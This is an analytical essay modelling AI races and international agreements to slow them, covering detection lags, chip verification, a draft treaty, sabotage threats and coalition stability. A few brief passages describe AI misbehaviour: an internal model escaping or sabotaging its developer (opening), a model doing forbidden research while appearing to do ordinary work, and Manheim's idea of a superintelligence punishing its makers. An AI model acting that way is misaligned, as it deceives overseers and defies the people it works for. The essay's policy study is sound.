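A lag of a few months matters only if the firms barely prefer pacing to racing. Firms close to indifferent between the two could benefit from letting an outside evaluator reveal their internal progress. However, this version leaves out the danger from models a firm has built but not yet deployed. If an internal model could escape or sabotage its developer's work, a secret race would be dangerous well before anyone outside could see it.

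The two economists also derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster in any equilibrium, whatever threats the firms make. A firm can always pause and rely on its rival to avoid a disaster that would ruin them both, which guarantees the firm a minimum payoff. Its rival can count on this when deciding whether to pause at an earlier stage, which raises the minimum again, and so on. A path so dangerous that the firms' average payoff fell below the minimum can't be an equilibrium. The proof requires r to be above a and g to be above one half, so it doesn't cover the example. The limit is lower than the danger of an all-out race only if the guaranteed minimum is worth more than racing.

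When the danger is low and firms discount the future heavily, no threat can sustain any restraint. For instance, with r = 0.45 and h = 0.08, two firms that start level with safety will race forever in every equilibrium.

### Near and distant finish lines

These firms have no finish line. However far one gets ahead, the other keeps earning something and can still catch up. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares races with near and distant finishes, using a model that was later simplified for the Safe-or-Unsafe experiment. Two teams work towards "AI supremacy" in some field and share the income from that field's market in each round. A safe team pays for precautions, while an unsafe team doesn't and moves s times as fast. The first to finish also wins a large prize. A team that is unsafe throughout has a chance p of a setback in which it loses everything, and in each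 round it may also get caught and earn nothing for that round.

Teams can use three of the four strategies from the last section: always safe, always unsafe, and reciprocity, which starts safe and then copies the rival. Teams again tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more.

When the finish is near, only the prize matters. Count it as 1, and count payoffs per round, so that finishing s times sooner is worth s times as much. Two safe teams each get an expected 1/2. Two unsafe teams each get (1 − p)s/2. Both are therefore better off safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. But a safe team gets nothing against an unsafe one, which gets (1 − p)s. If a team thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, being safe pays only if

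1/2 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2,

which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, the teams would all do better to be safe, but unsafe play takes over.

Reciprocity doesn't help in a near race. A reciprocating team falls behind after one safe round and never catches up, because its rival keeps moving just as fast. It loses the whole prize, as a team that was always safe would.

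When the finish is distant, the prize adds almost nothing to income per round, and one bad round out of thousands hardly matters. A reciprocating team facing an unsafe rival loses a little at the start and then does as well as the rival. Two reciprocating teams both stay safe. In an example with a market worth 4 per round, precautions that cost 1, s = 1.5 and a 10% chance that an unsafe team is caught, reciprocity has the advantage over unsafe play when p is above 25%, while unconditional safety has it only when p is above 56%.

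The 25% figure is probably too low. In their payoff table, Han and colleagues apply the risk of a setback to teams that are always unsafe, but not to reciprocating teams that have switched to unsafe play. Yet they describe the risk as growing with every unsafe round, whichever team plays it. If reciprocating teams also face the risk, the threshold rises to just under 50%. Reciprocity still does better than unconditional safety, but by a smaller margin.

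This correction also affects one of the paper's more surprising conclusions, that teams in some distant races are too cautious and should take more risks. In the example, two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones only if p is above about 50%. In the original table, reciprocity keeps teams safe from 25% upwards, so between 25% and about 50% they earn less than they would if both were unsafe. With the correction, the two thresholds are the same and the excess caution disappears. Excess caution can still arise when outsiders often catch unsafe teams. But the calculation counts only the teams' own earnings, so it is a weak argument for encouraging risks that might hurt anyone else.

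Near and distant races differ mostly because of how much a late response matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that races in secret gains a valuable but not decisive lead, so pacing can survive even if rivals respond years late. If a small lead won everything, even a short delay could tempt a firm to cheat. Beliefs about how close the finish is may matter as much as how close it actually is. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) warn in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, an early draft, that advertising artificial general intelligence as imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions.

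### When stopping ends the danger

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that pauses above the safety level is still in danger, because having a powerful system is itself risky. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes instead that only building more powerful systems is dangerous. Disaster in effect lies at some unknown level of capability, and firms that stop before reaching it can safely keep the systems they have. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can't start again.

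If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. The limit is the point where the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. No equilibrium takes firms past it, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. The same argument works for more than two firms. However, the leading firm always goes at least as far as a monopolist would.

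The limit depends on firms noticing quickly when a rival stops. With a, b and r from the earlier example and a danger of 0.35 a year during development, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes if a firm needs more than two years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. Whichever firm stops first is still exposed to the danger from its rival's work, and it falls further behind until the rival notices.

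Firms may also doubt that a rival would ever stop. Faster news that a firm has stopped makes stopping first less risky, because a willing rival soon follows. But it also means a firm loses less by continuing until the other has stopped, which tempts both to wait. In one example, each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would stop. With one-year periods, the firms can still stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore make matters worse for rivals who deeply distrust each other.

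### More firms, a prize and safety that takes effort

Gan changes several assumptions at once. Two or more labs compete, every lab's research adds to the danger, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Gan sets up the main case so that three racing labs each spend 50% on capability and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes these figures and uses the model to show how the danger changes from there.

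| Situation | Share spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| Three labs under the best common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, but this drop is only about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to follow the rule would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

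This outcome seems much worse than the pacing equilibrium, but the labs in Gan's model choose their research share once and keep it. Pacing is an equilibrium because labs can wait for a follower to catch up and respond when a rival speeds up, and Gan's labs can do neither. Gan's numbers therefore apply better to labs that can't see each other's choices or respond to them in time. If three or more labs can do both, restraint may do better than in Gan's model, though each lab would have to respond as the others expect.

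The two models also differ on whether better safety slows a race. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5% to 25% leads the labs to raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all they have left. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. No speed is completely safe in this model, so better safety makes extra speed less dangerous, and the labs go faster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, there is a safe speed, and better safety raises it. I suspect real safety research partly raises the safe speed and partly makes going faster than that less dangerous.

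The other doubtful assumption behind pacing is that safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Slower development might also slow safety research, because researchers may need the newest models to learn how to control them. If g fell from 0.5 to 0.3 under pacing in the earlier example, pacing would be worth 5.3 instead of 6.7, and the danger above which firms prefer it to racing would rise from 0.10 to 0.14. But if firms moved researchers from capability to safety while pacing, safety research could speed up.

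Gan describes how self-interest could slow labs all the way to the common rule's pace. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so there would be no prize for speed. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's systems, so a lab would face all of the danger it added instead of a fraction. Real publication falls well short of this because even a short delay gives the publisher a head start, labs can keep their best ideas private, and foreign rivals who read the findings may publish nothing in return.

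## Whether cheating on an agreement pays

Rivals who won't slow down for their own sake might still do so as part of an agreement. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei said he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". No court can force the United States and China to keep an agreement, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side prefers to keep it. Whether they do depends on how much a side gains by cheating before the other responds, and how much it loses afterwards.

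### How long a breach can go unanswered

Suppose two rivals have agreed to hold back, and one starts racing in secret. It earns T in each period until the other responds, k periods later. From then on both race, and each earns P in every period. Keeping the agreement would have earned R in every period. With a discount factor of δ, the two choices are worth:

- R/(1 − δ) for keeping the agreement
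- [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ) for breaking it

Keeping it is at least as good if

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the earlier worked example with a disaster loss of 100, T = 80, R = 50 and P = 20. If these are payoffs per quarter, the right-hand side is 30/60, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9 a quarter, δ^k is 0.53 after six quarters and 0.48 after seven, so the agreement holds with a detection lag of six quarters but not seven. With more patient rivals, at δ = 0.95, it would hold with a lag of up to 13 quarters.

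The lag lasts until the other side can respond, which may be long after a spy's first report, because analysts have to agree on what the evidence means and politicians have to decide what to do about it.

An agreement can hold even if inspectors miss some breaches. In this example, it holds if their chance of catching a cheat is the same every quarter and at least 11%. At 11%, a cheat would go uncaught for nine quarters on average. That is longer than the six quarters in the fixed-lag case, but the cheat also risks losing everything in the first quarter or two, when the loss matters most. False alarms make honesty worth less. If inspectors have a 2% chance each quarter of wrongly accusing an honest party, and the agreement then collapses, the required chance of catching a cheat rises to 15%.

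The condition covers only the temptation to cheat. An honest party must also consider how much it could lose before it noticed a breach. In the example, S is −46, so each quarter of undetected cheating lowers the victim's payoff by 96 and raises the cheat's by only 30. If detection takes six quarters, a state should sign only if it thinks its rival is at least 51% likely to comply. If detection takes one quarter, that threshold falls to 18%. Faster detection therefore makes agreements possible between rivals who trust each other less. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, similarly argue that verification could give the two countries more room to cooperate on cross-border risks.

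In a stag hunt, where nobody gains by cheating on a partner who complies, inspections are useful only for reassurance.

The condition fails if k periods of cheating are enough to win outright. The cheat then never falls back to P, because the race is over. If it keeps earning 80 a quarter for ever, it prefers cheating however patient it is. Even a 25% chance that the cheat wins before anyone responds cuts the longest tolerable lag from six quarters to three, and at 50% no lag is short enough to deter cheating.

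So the detection lag has to be shorter than the time a cheater would need to win, which arms controllers call the breakout time. An agreement can help by shortening the lag or lengthening the breakout time.

### What inspectors can see

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are the easiest thing to monitor. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how large a data centre must be for others to find it, measuring size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its buildings and power use. Intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

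New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine required to produce them. China's own chip industry is a growing exception.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to track existing chips. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, a mechanism on each chip could report its location remotely, which would be less intrusive but needs more development. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for on-chip controls that could withstand a government trying to cheat in secret.

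Even if inspectors knew where a chip was, they would still have to work out whether it was training a new model or running a finished one, which is known as inference. They could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun some of the work that an operator had declared and compare the results. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did, so slow cables could block training while allowing inference.

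Algorithms are much harder to monitor. A researcher can find a better training method with a few chips, and the discovery fits in a short document. A finished model is a file that its developer can keep and use internally without telling anyone. To detect either, inspectors depend mostly on what people tell them. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, few enough for interviews and whistleblower schemes to be practical.

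Inspectors could also work inside the labs. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an article from AI Frontiers, proposes placing them alongside employees, with the right to ask questions and examine equipment. Much of the evidence already exists, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments. Their presence would make it hard to hide a large project in a known lab, but it wouldn't help them find a secret one elsewhere, which a government determined to cheat would probably build.

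*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It predicts that states could check rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That is encouraging, but a few years is a long time if superintelligence may be close.

### The 2025 draft agreement

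Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe. They wrote out the text of a treaty to do this. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto its decisions. The main limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

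| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

A separate limit of 10²³ operations covers further training of existing models. The ban would have applied to some models trained with far less computation than the largest in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and better algorithms will achieve more with each operation.

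Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster of 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. Chips in declared facilities could keep running existing models under inspection. States would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide.

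Better algorithms could undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations could match what 10²⁴ achieves today, and developers could do it without approval. A single discovery can equal two years of this progress and may come without warning. The draft therefore restricts research, although research is the hardest activity for inspectors to see.

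Developers might also avoid building large clusters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out that new methods could let them train frontier models on hardware spread over many places. If communication between sites took no time, 100 sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week. If communication made the work ten times slower, it would take about ten weeks. The draft bans linking small clusters, but a ban doesn't help inspectors find them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) also addresses this problem. Slow cables would also be a weaker safeguard if developers learned to train over ordinary internet connections.

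*Is a pause enforceable?* raises the worry that any such policy may break down once dangerous training runs are small enough. Nobody knows how small that is, so an agreement might work well for years and then fail suddenly.

The draft also leaves the world's AI chips intact, so a state that decided to cheat openly could move fast. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. A cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to respond. They chose the more permissive version so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to make up for the shorter breakout time.

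Inference is another weak point, because a capable enough model could do forbidden research while appearing to do ordinary work. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously good enough for this to matter much. Models have improved much since then, so an agreement signed now would need closer checks than they proposed. They also say that political support for their treaty does not yet exist.

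### When inspections endanger the inspected

States seldom accept inspections, which is puzzling if inspections make agreements work. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and it would gain from doing so because both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

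They also show that if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a side that was cheated would face the same contest it would have faced without a deal. This argument applies to an AI pause only if both sides could restart equally fast. If the honest side had dismissed its researchers while the other kept its own in reserve, perfect monitoring would reveal that the honest side was falling behind but wouldn't help it catch up.

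Real inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack.

In the example where the chance of catching a cheat must be at least 11%, keeping the agreement forever is worth 500 to each side. Suppose the inspecting state could instead attack, or start racing with the advantage of what it had learned, and that this is worth 380 plus 8 for every percentage point in the chance of catching a cheat. The agreement is then safe for the inspected state if that chance is no higher than 15%, so any level from 11% to 15% works. If each point is worth 12 instead of 8, the safe maximum falls to 10%, below the 11% needed, and no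 level of inspection satisfies both sides.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but the inspectors never saw enough to reassure anyone, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great powers managed to limit only their largest warships, which spies could count from outside. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor for itself, and accepted inspections in the rare cases where these would reveal little else.

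These cases fit the theory well, though Coe and Vaynman chose them. The arms races in the three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending a better form of inspection would have prevented.

For AI, the severity of the trade-off depends on what else inspectors could see. Counting chips and measuring power use exposes little, but reading training code could expose what a rival most wants to copy, so the leader has more to lose from it. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would see the code and data for medium-sized training runs but couldn't take storage devices away. Military and intelligence sites could have less intrusive checks, which would protect their secrets but also make them attractive places to cheat.

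A laggard, by contrast, fears that its rival could use a register of data centres to choose what to bomb. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in known places, because states could disable them more easily, which would deter cheating. But a state that doubts its rival's intentions may see the register as a reason not to sign.

Special hardware could ease the trade-off. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme in which states would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. If the hardware could confirm that a chip had not done large-scale training, and reveal nothing else, inspectors would learn less that they could exploit. But both sides would have to trust the hardware, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

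### If a party that stops can't restart

A state that catches a rival cheating can normally start racing again, but the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, can't restart once they have stopped. In their model, a detection lag hurts the firm that stops first instead of rewarding a cheat.

With a, b and r from the earlier pacing example and a constant danger of h a year during development, racing until disaster is an equilibrium if the average lag is longer than

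(h − a + b)/(ra) years.

For h = 0.35, this formula gives the two-year limit mentioned earlier. At h = 0.5 the limit rises to four years, because greater danger makes endless racing less attractive. Doubling the rate at which firms discount the future halves the limit. The firms may still stop together when the lag exceeds the limit.

When news travels faster than this, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second because the later one ends up slightly ahead. Waiting gains a firm little when news arrives quickly, and both firms are in danger in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast enough monitoring, the expected delay past the point where firms would stop under perfect monitoring is at most roughly proportional to the lag.

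Fast monitoring can't make up for a complete lack of trust, however. In one of their examples, racing forever is worth about 1.2 times a firm's current yearly profit. Stopping is worth 10 times that profit if the rival follows at once, but only about 0.7 times if the rival never stops. Even with instant monitoring, a firm will stop first only if it sees at least about a 5% chance that its rival would follow. That threshold is low, but inspectors can't lower it further, because they report what a rival has done, not what it will do. Stopping would be less risky for a party that could restart, so agreements should include a way to resume.

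An agreement may also be harder to keep if the parties wait until the danger is obvious. Fudenberg and Koh consider a danger that remains after everyone stops, because dangerous systems are already in use. Stopping then protects a firm only from further increases in danger. If the danger grows by 0.1 a year for every year of progress, a firm with the numbers above stops when the existing danger is 0.05 a year but carries on when it is 0.15. The greater existing danger leaves the firm less future to protect, so it has less reason to be careful.

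### Racing again and sanctions

The simplest punishment for a breach is to start racing again. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival who races. But it hurts the punisher as much as the cheater. In the example, both sides' payoffs fall from 50 a quarter to 20, and both face the risk of disaster that the agreement was meant to prevent. They would soon be tempted to forgive the breach and restore the agreement, and the threat is a weaker deterrent to a cheater who expects quick forgiveness.

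How soon they can safely forgive depends on the detection lag. The table shows how long the return to racing must last to deter cheating, if both then go back to restraint:

| Detection lag | Shortest punishment that works |
|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 2 quarters |
| 2 quarters | 3 quarters |
| 4 quarters | 2 years |
| 6 quarters | More than 5 years |

So fast detection makes punishment much less dangerous for everyone. The table assumes the cheater doesn't keep a lead from its secret work. If it did, the two sides would not be returning to the same agreement.

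Sanctions can add to the cheat's losses. If they add 20 a quarter for ever, the agreement survives a lag of nine quarters instead of six. They also don't make an AI disaster more likely. But sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, and each country would rather others imposed them. A threat to cut off chips is also weaker once export controls have already cut them off.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use economic pressure earlier. He argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The detection-lag condition supports his point about second place. If shared restraint is worth 35 a quarter to the laggard instead of 50, with all else equal, the longest detection lag at which restraint can hold falls from six quarters to two. Pressure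 might still make a laggard sign such a deal, but it would then have to be monitored much more closely.

### The threat of sabotage

Resuming the race or imposing sanctions comes too late if the cheat has already won. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a threat meant to stop a state before it wins. If a state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The threat could back up an agreement or restrain states that had none.

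For the threat of sabotage to deter a state, rivals must see the project in time, be able to damage it, and be willing to do so. Suppose each of these is independently 80% likely. Sabotage then stops the project only 51% of the time. If the attempt takes resources worth 60, a state would be deterred from trying for a prize worth 100 but would go ahead for one worth 200.

One objection is that rivals might miss the decisive step, which could be a new algorithm or a training run on scattered chips. Neither would show up on a satellite image. A bid for superintelligence may also be hard to tell from ordinary commercial progress. Supporters can reply that large projects still need many chips and people, which spies can watch, and that rivals don't need certainty before they act. This reply is reasonable for large projects, but acting on weak evidence means sometimes attacking a state that was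 keeping its word.

The second premise is that rivals can attack the cheat's data centres effectively. A cheating state could protect its data centres, disconnect them from the internet, spread them out and keep copies of its models, so an attack might delay it by only a few months. That may be enough, since the aim is to stop the cheat from winning before others can respond. Data centres also depend on power and cooling, which are hard to protect completely. But if each attack caused only a short delay, the attackers would have to keep succeeding against a target that learned from each one.

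The credibility of the sabotage threat is doubtful because the likely targets have nuclear weapons. A state would carry out the threat only if it feared losing the race more than it feared the response. Suppose a state would lose 400 units of value if a rival won and 4,000 in a war, and sabotage would work 80% of the time. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the chance that it starts a war is below 8%. Supporters can answer that the first steps would be covert and deniable, which lowers that chance, and that a state facing permanent domination would accept a larger risk. The second answer holds only if the state believes superintelligence would be decisive. A state that doubts this has less reason to fear the project and little reason to attack it.

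As for limited escalation, *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* warns that such a balance would be deeply uneasy and could turn into a shooting war. A state whose data centre fails may not know whether the cause was an accident, a modest cyberattack or the start of a larger attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Both measures would help, but they would also make a first attack seem less dangerous to the attacker, so there might be more attacks.

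The threat of sabotage is therefore most convincing against a huge, visible project in a known place, which inspectors would probably find too. Small, hidden projects are hard for both inspectors and saboteurs to find, so sabotage does little to fill the gaps in verification. It also worsens Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because a state that expects sabotage has more reason to keep inspectors out.

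### Punishment by the AI itself

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that the superintelligence itself could punish a cheat, even after the cheat had won. He proposes a widely endorsed public statement that whoever builds such a system in breach of an agreement should lose more than they gained. A future system would probably learn of the statement from its training data. If it shared ordinary human ideas of fairness, it might refuse to reward its makers, or might punish them.

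This addresses what happens when the detection-lag condition fails. Suppose a cheat wins outright after two quarters and would then earn 80 a quarter for ever, but the system might cut this to 20. The cheat is deterred only if it thinks the chance of that cut is at least 62%. If the system would instead cut the payoff to −40, a 31% chance is enough. Nobody can be sure how a future system would behave, so it is sensible to make the punishment more than proportionate.

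Manheim's proposal needs no inspectors, and its supporters don't have to agree on the rules of a treaty first. He sees it as a way to reinforce other agreements and expects it to shift incentives at least marginally.

The weak point is that the cheater would train the system. Manheim accepts that a developer might build an AI that obeys its owners and ignores earlier promises, but argues that such a system would be untrustworthy and therefore disastrous for its owners too. This is not very persuasive, because many governments would consider an obedient system trustworthy and one that might punish its owners a failure. The two sides might also disagree about who broke the agreement first, and each would expect the system to take its side. A developer who took the threat seriously would also have a strong reason to train the system not to carry it out.

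## How many must join for an agreement to hold

The last section covered actors that sign an agreement and then cheat. An actor can also refuse to sign and still benefit from the safety that others' restraint provides. Inspectors can't prevent this, because the actor has broken no promise. An agreement among many actors therefore has to give each of them a reason to join as well as a reason to comply.

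### When a coalition is stable

In 1983, the economist Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors studied the same problem in cartels. Members of a cartel sell less to keep the price up, while a firm outside it can sell as much as it likes at the higher price. They called a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines the stability of treaties over shared resources.

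Suppose there are ten actors. An actor that holds back loses 3, but its restraint makes everyone a little safer, which gives each of the ten a benefit of 1. No actor would hold back alone, since it would lose 3 to gain 1. The members of an agreement decide together whether to hold back, and they do so only if it leaves them better off.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
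| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 | – |

Exactly four actors join. The fourth member gets 1 by staying. If it left, the other three would only break even, so they would abandon the agreement too and the leaver would get 0. A fifth actor gets 4 by staying out and only 2 by joining, so it stays out. For the same reason, any member of a five-actor agreement would gain by leaving, since the other four would carry on.

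The four members and six outsiders together gain 28, compared with 70 if all ten held back. With a hundred actors, still only four would join, and they would achieve 4% of the possible gain. Barrett's gloomy conclusion is that agreements of this kind do little when many countries share the resource.

Making restraint cheaper doesn't solve the problem:

| Cost of restraint | Members | Total gain | Total gain if all ten held back |
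|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3 | 4 | 28 | 70 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

When restraint requires little sacrifice, two members gain enough to keep an agreement going on their own, so the others can stay out without ending it. When restraint requires a large sacrifice, nearly everyone must join for the agreement to hold, but then there is little to gain. A large membership can therefore be a sign that an agreement isn't achieving much.

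The ten could threaten to race again if anyone left. But if one did leave, the other nine would each get 6 by continuing to hold back and 0 by racing, so the leaver would expect them not to carry out the threat. Barrett also analysed a repeated game in which threats must be ones that players wouldn't renegotiate away, and reached a similar conclusion.

Real agreements are often bigger than the example allows. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* puts the average environmental agreement at 25 countries. Some agreements require little of their members. In the first period of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, 35 countries promised to cut emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels. Other agreements include mechanisms that change the payoffs.

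### Why a race is harder

Outsiders in the example benefit only from the safety that members provide, but in a race they also gain an advantage over members. Suppose that each member loses 0.5 to every actor still racing. Five members would then get 5 − 3 − 2.5 = −0.5 each, which is worse than having no agreement. It now takes six members to make restraint worthwhile, and the temptation to stay out is greater. A seventh actor would get 9 outside the agreement and 2.5 inside it.

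| Loss to each racer | Members needed before restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 7 | 10 |

In the last row, nine members would each lose 1 by holding back while the tenth raced, so if any member left, the rest would start racing again. The leaver would then get 0 instead of 7, which makes an agreement of all ten stable. But such an agreement can't start small and grow, and it depends on members noticing a departure quickly.

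It also requires a lot of trust. Suppose that the most reckless actor sets the danger for everyone, as in Polborn's model, so that each actor gets 10 if all hold back and nothing if even one races. Holding back still lowers an actor's payoff by 3. An actor should then hold back if it sees at least a 30% chance that all the others will. With one rival, it needs to be 30% confident in that rival, but with nine who decide independently, it needs to be 87% confident in each.

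### Who counts as capable

Most states and companies don't need to join an agreement on frontier AI, because they couldn't build it. An actor's membership matters if it could reach a dangerous level of capability before the members could respond. Climate negotiators face a similar choice, and VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* favours talks among only the twenty or so largest emitters over talks among every member of the United Nations.

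Cheap imitation increases the number of developers that must join an agreement. If the leaders stopped, the best open-weight developers could catch up within a year at their current pace, though they would probably slow down as they got close because there would be less left to copy. The cost of catching up would also keep falling. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $37 million in three years. An agreement that includes every capable actor when it starts may therefore not include them all later, unless its members also limit the publication of model weights and training methods.

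An agreement needs fewer members if they are governments rather than companies. The leading closed models come from American companies and the leading open-weight ones from Chinese companies, so two governments could bind most of the developers at the frontier. Taiwan and the Netherlands could also do more than most other countries to help an agreement hold, by refusing to sell chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside it.

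### From free riding to tipping

A minimum-participation clause keeps an agreement from taking effect until enough actors have joined. If the clause requires all ten in the original example, an actor that refuses gets 0 and one that joins can get 7, so all ten should join. But if nine have joined and the tenth refuses, the nine would get 6 each by going ahead without it, so they will want to drop the clause. The tenth may therefore hold out in the hope of getting 9.

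In the race where each restrainer loses 7 to every racer, the nine would lose by going ahead without the tenth, so the tenth can't expect them to. The clause is therefore more believable in a race than in the original example. But an actor that can block an agreement can also demand something in return for signing. After the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to back its entry into the World Trade Organization.

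Conditional promises can have the same effect without a treaty. Each of ten actors could promise to hold back once the other nine have made the same promise. Nobody has to slow down until all ten have promised, so nobody risks slowing down alone.

Trade measures make staying out more expensive as the agreement grows. Suppose that each member in the original example restricts trade with outsiders, at no cost to itself, and that this costs every outsider 0.45. Joining used to make an outsider worse off by 2. With n members, it now changes the outsider's payoff by 0.45n − 2:

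| Existing members | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next actor's gain from joining | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1.15 | 1.6 | 2.05 |

The fifth actor is slightly reluctant to join. If the first four pay it 0.3 to do so, the sixth then gains by joining without payment, and so do the remaining four. The same tipping that drew developers into a race now draws them into the agreement. Once all ten have joined, any member would lose 2.05 by leaving, so the payment can stop.

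Benefits that only members receive work the same way as penalties on outsiders. AI powers could offer members access to advanced models, computing power or safety research, much as the leader in Stafford and Trager's analysis shares discoveries with a laggard. The benefit must be hard for outsiders to copy.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. They agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty combined several of these devices:

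- It could take effect only after at least 11 countries had ratified it, and these had to account for at least two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986.
- Members had to stop importing CFCs from outsiders, and later to stop exporting to them as well.
- Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to make the cuts.

The treaty took effect in January 1989, but China and India stayed out. They used little CFC per person, but their huge populations were starting to buy refrigerators, so their growing use could have undone much of the treaty's benefit. In 1990, the members created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. It would have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Each time a country joined, those still outside had fewer countries to trade CFCs with, which is how one reluctant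 country's decision to join can bring in others. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

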